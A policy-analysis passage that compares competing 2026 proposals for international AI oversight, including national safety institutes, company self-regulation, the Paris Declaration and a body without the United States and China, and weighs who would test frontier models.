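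The idea spread quickly among leaders who knew one another. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney chaired for seven years. That board agrees on rules for banks and reviews whether its members apply them, but it has no legal power over any bank. If Carney has the same arrangement in mind for AI, the new body would be much easier to create than an AI equivalent of the IAEA, but would depend on national authorities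 to check compliance.

### The companies' plans

*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the leaders' call echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body. About nine days earlier, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that Chen (2026) summarised as a plan to slow the technology down (*Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). In the same essay, he said that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Permanent access is valuable because evaluators can see how a company behaves between releases, when nobody has sent them a model to test. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and could presumably end it. A global body backed by a treaty could give evaluators a right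 to such access.

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September, ahead of Altman's speech at the UN. The company proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, as well as common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, and wanted the United States to lead. Curi (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that the plan followed talks between the United States and China.

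OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that strong national institutions, such as the US institute, can evaluate frontier systems and support independent assessors. A network of these institutions would then agree on shared methods. Under this plan, American inspectors would inspect American companies, whereas in 2023 Altman asked for an international authority that would inspect companies itself.

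OpenAI's aims have also become more ambitious, and it now says it will seek compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would need stronger verification than a rule about incident reports, because a company could gain a large lead by secretly breaking it. Foreign governments would have to trust the US institute to report an American company that broke the limit.

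OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a body to regulate themselves, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules, sends its own examiners into firms, and can fine or expel them. It works because American law requires most brokers to belong and a government commission supervises it. Without such a law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. OpenAI has said it will begin voluntarily, with or without government support. Amodei warned on 30 November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules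 as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He and his company's partners can still defend the body as a stopgap until Congress acts. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have shown interest in AI legislation, though Stanton expects a chilly response from the White House.

### The governments' plans for 2027

Britain did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and the United States opposes new AI oversight bodies there. Burnham could more plausibly get an agreement on reporting incidents or comparing test results than a new agency.

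Burnham's principle that independent experts should be able to check companies, possibly from inside, suggests a role for the UK institute. Britain is also building links with the countries behind the September call. In the Cabinet Office's non-binding *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers from the two countries agreed to explore closer work between the UK institute and AI Norway, including sharing their testing practices. They also planned to look for ways their separate international initiatives could support each other.

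Britain, France and Japan, none of which had signed the September call, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. It makes national authorities responsible for setting or recognising safety standards, and companies promised to comply with them under those authorities' oversight. Independent third parties would evaluate the models, and the network of institutes would help make their results comparable. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised to build ways to shut models down, even during training.

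The text of the Paris call for AI safety and security seems to have changed after the ceremony. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The copy that the Government of the Netherlands posted the next day names nine governments and adds verification to the list. It does not provide for an inspectorate, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak.

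Guterres set the most demanding timetable. In November he asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, and said that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to complete the work. The IAEA was founded about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, even though both superpowers wanted it. A year might be enough to write a statement of principles that governments could adopt when they review the Global Digital Compact.

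### Who would do the testing

The table compares the plans. Where a sponsor has not clearly said publicly who would do the testing, the entry is inferred from the sponsor's current practice or from the organisation it wants to copy.

| Plan | Who sets the standard | Likely testers | Effect on national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | A new international institution | Independent evaluators | Could supply tests, perhaps under the institution's supervision |
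| Carney's body | The body, with its members | National authorities | Supply the testing |
| Anthropic's global body | The body | Outside evaluators with permanent access | Could work alongside private evaluators |
| OpenAI's US-led plan | National and international bodies, with the US leading | National institutes | Supply the testing and agree on methods |
| Companies' standards body | The body, on which companies would have a say | Its own examiners | Could lose routine tests to it |
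| UK's G20 agreement | G20 governments | Independent experts | Supply some of the testing |
| Paris Declaration | National authorities | Independent third parties | Help make methods and results comparable |
| Guterres's framework | UN members | For states to negotiate | For states to negotiate |

No government has proposed replacing the national institutes, which is sensible. A new agency would need years to hire people who can test models for cyber and biological risks, and security services would probably share even less with it than with an allied country's institute. Only the companies' body could take over much of the institutes' work, and governments would still want to keep the classified tests.

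An international body could supervise the national institutes, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's aviation authority and leaves the airlines to that authority. It could check whether an institute had enough access, sound methods and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. The US institute could then keep American secrets at home, and people abroad would have some reason to believe it when it said a model was safe. The institute might not pass in its present form, because it is tasked with promoting American AI and faces restrictions on what it publishes. A failed audit would be awkward for the US government, but it would be useful information for everyone else.

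### A body without the United States and China

Critics of the September call can point out that its signatories host almost none of the companies they want to control. An institution they founded could write a good standard but still have no right to enter the sites where companies train leading models. American companies could not simply volunteer to let it in either, as Britain's loss of access in September showed.

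Supporters reply that a standard can influence even those who reject it. Canada and Norway also led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which helped to shrink the trade in mines even though the United States, China and Russia never joined. The precedent is now less encouraging, because Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September call, have since left the mine treaty out of fear of Russia. The comparison is also imperfect because mines stay where they are laid, while a country that bans an unsafe model can still be attacked with it from abroad.

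Members would have more influence if they jointly barred companies from selling a model until an approved evaluator had tested it. The EU, Canada, Australia and the other members are together a much larger market than Britain alone, so a company might well accept a few weeks of testing to keep those customers. The threat would not work for models that anyone can download, and the US government might retaliate, since opposing "burdensome" foreign rules is one of its institute's official tasks. Barring sales is still the only penalty within the signatories' power, but their text does not include it.

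Companies can also make promises that their governments will not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not. Neither published list of signatories includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. At the UN in September, Altman and Amodei had warned of losing control of AI and called for global cooperation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Their support would mean more if they agreed in advance to let a foreign evaluator in, even when no law required it.

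Members could also share expertise. Moldova and Latvia are unlikely to build large testing institutes, but a common pool of evaluators could examine Chinese open-weight models for them. This would be useful, but it is research and training rather than compliance checks, and the existing network, which includes the United States, already does some of it. Countries that mainly want expertise could get it sooner by funding the network than by negotiating a new institution.

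The objection therefore applies to inspection but not to standards. A body without either power could not verify frontier AI development, and its founders should not suggest that it could. It could still define serious incidents, set conditions for selling models to its members and audit institutes that volunteered. The two powers might join later. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect, although the United States and the Soviet Union had been members from the start.
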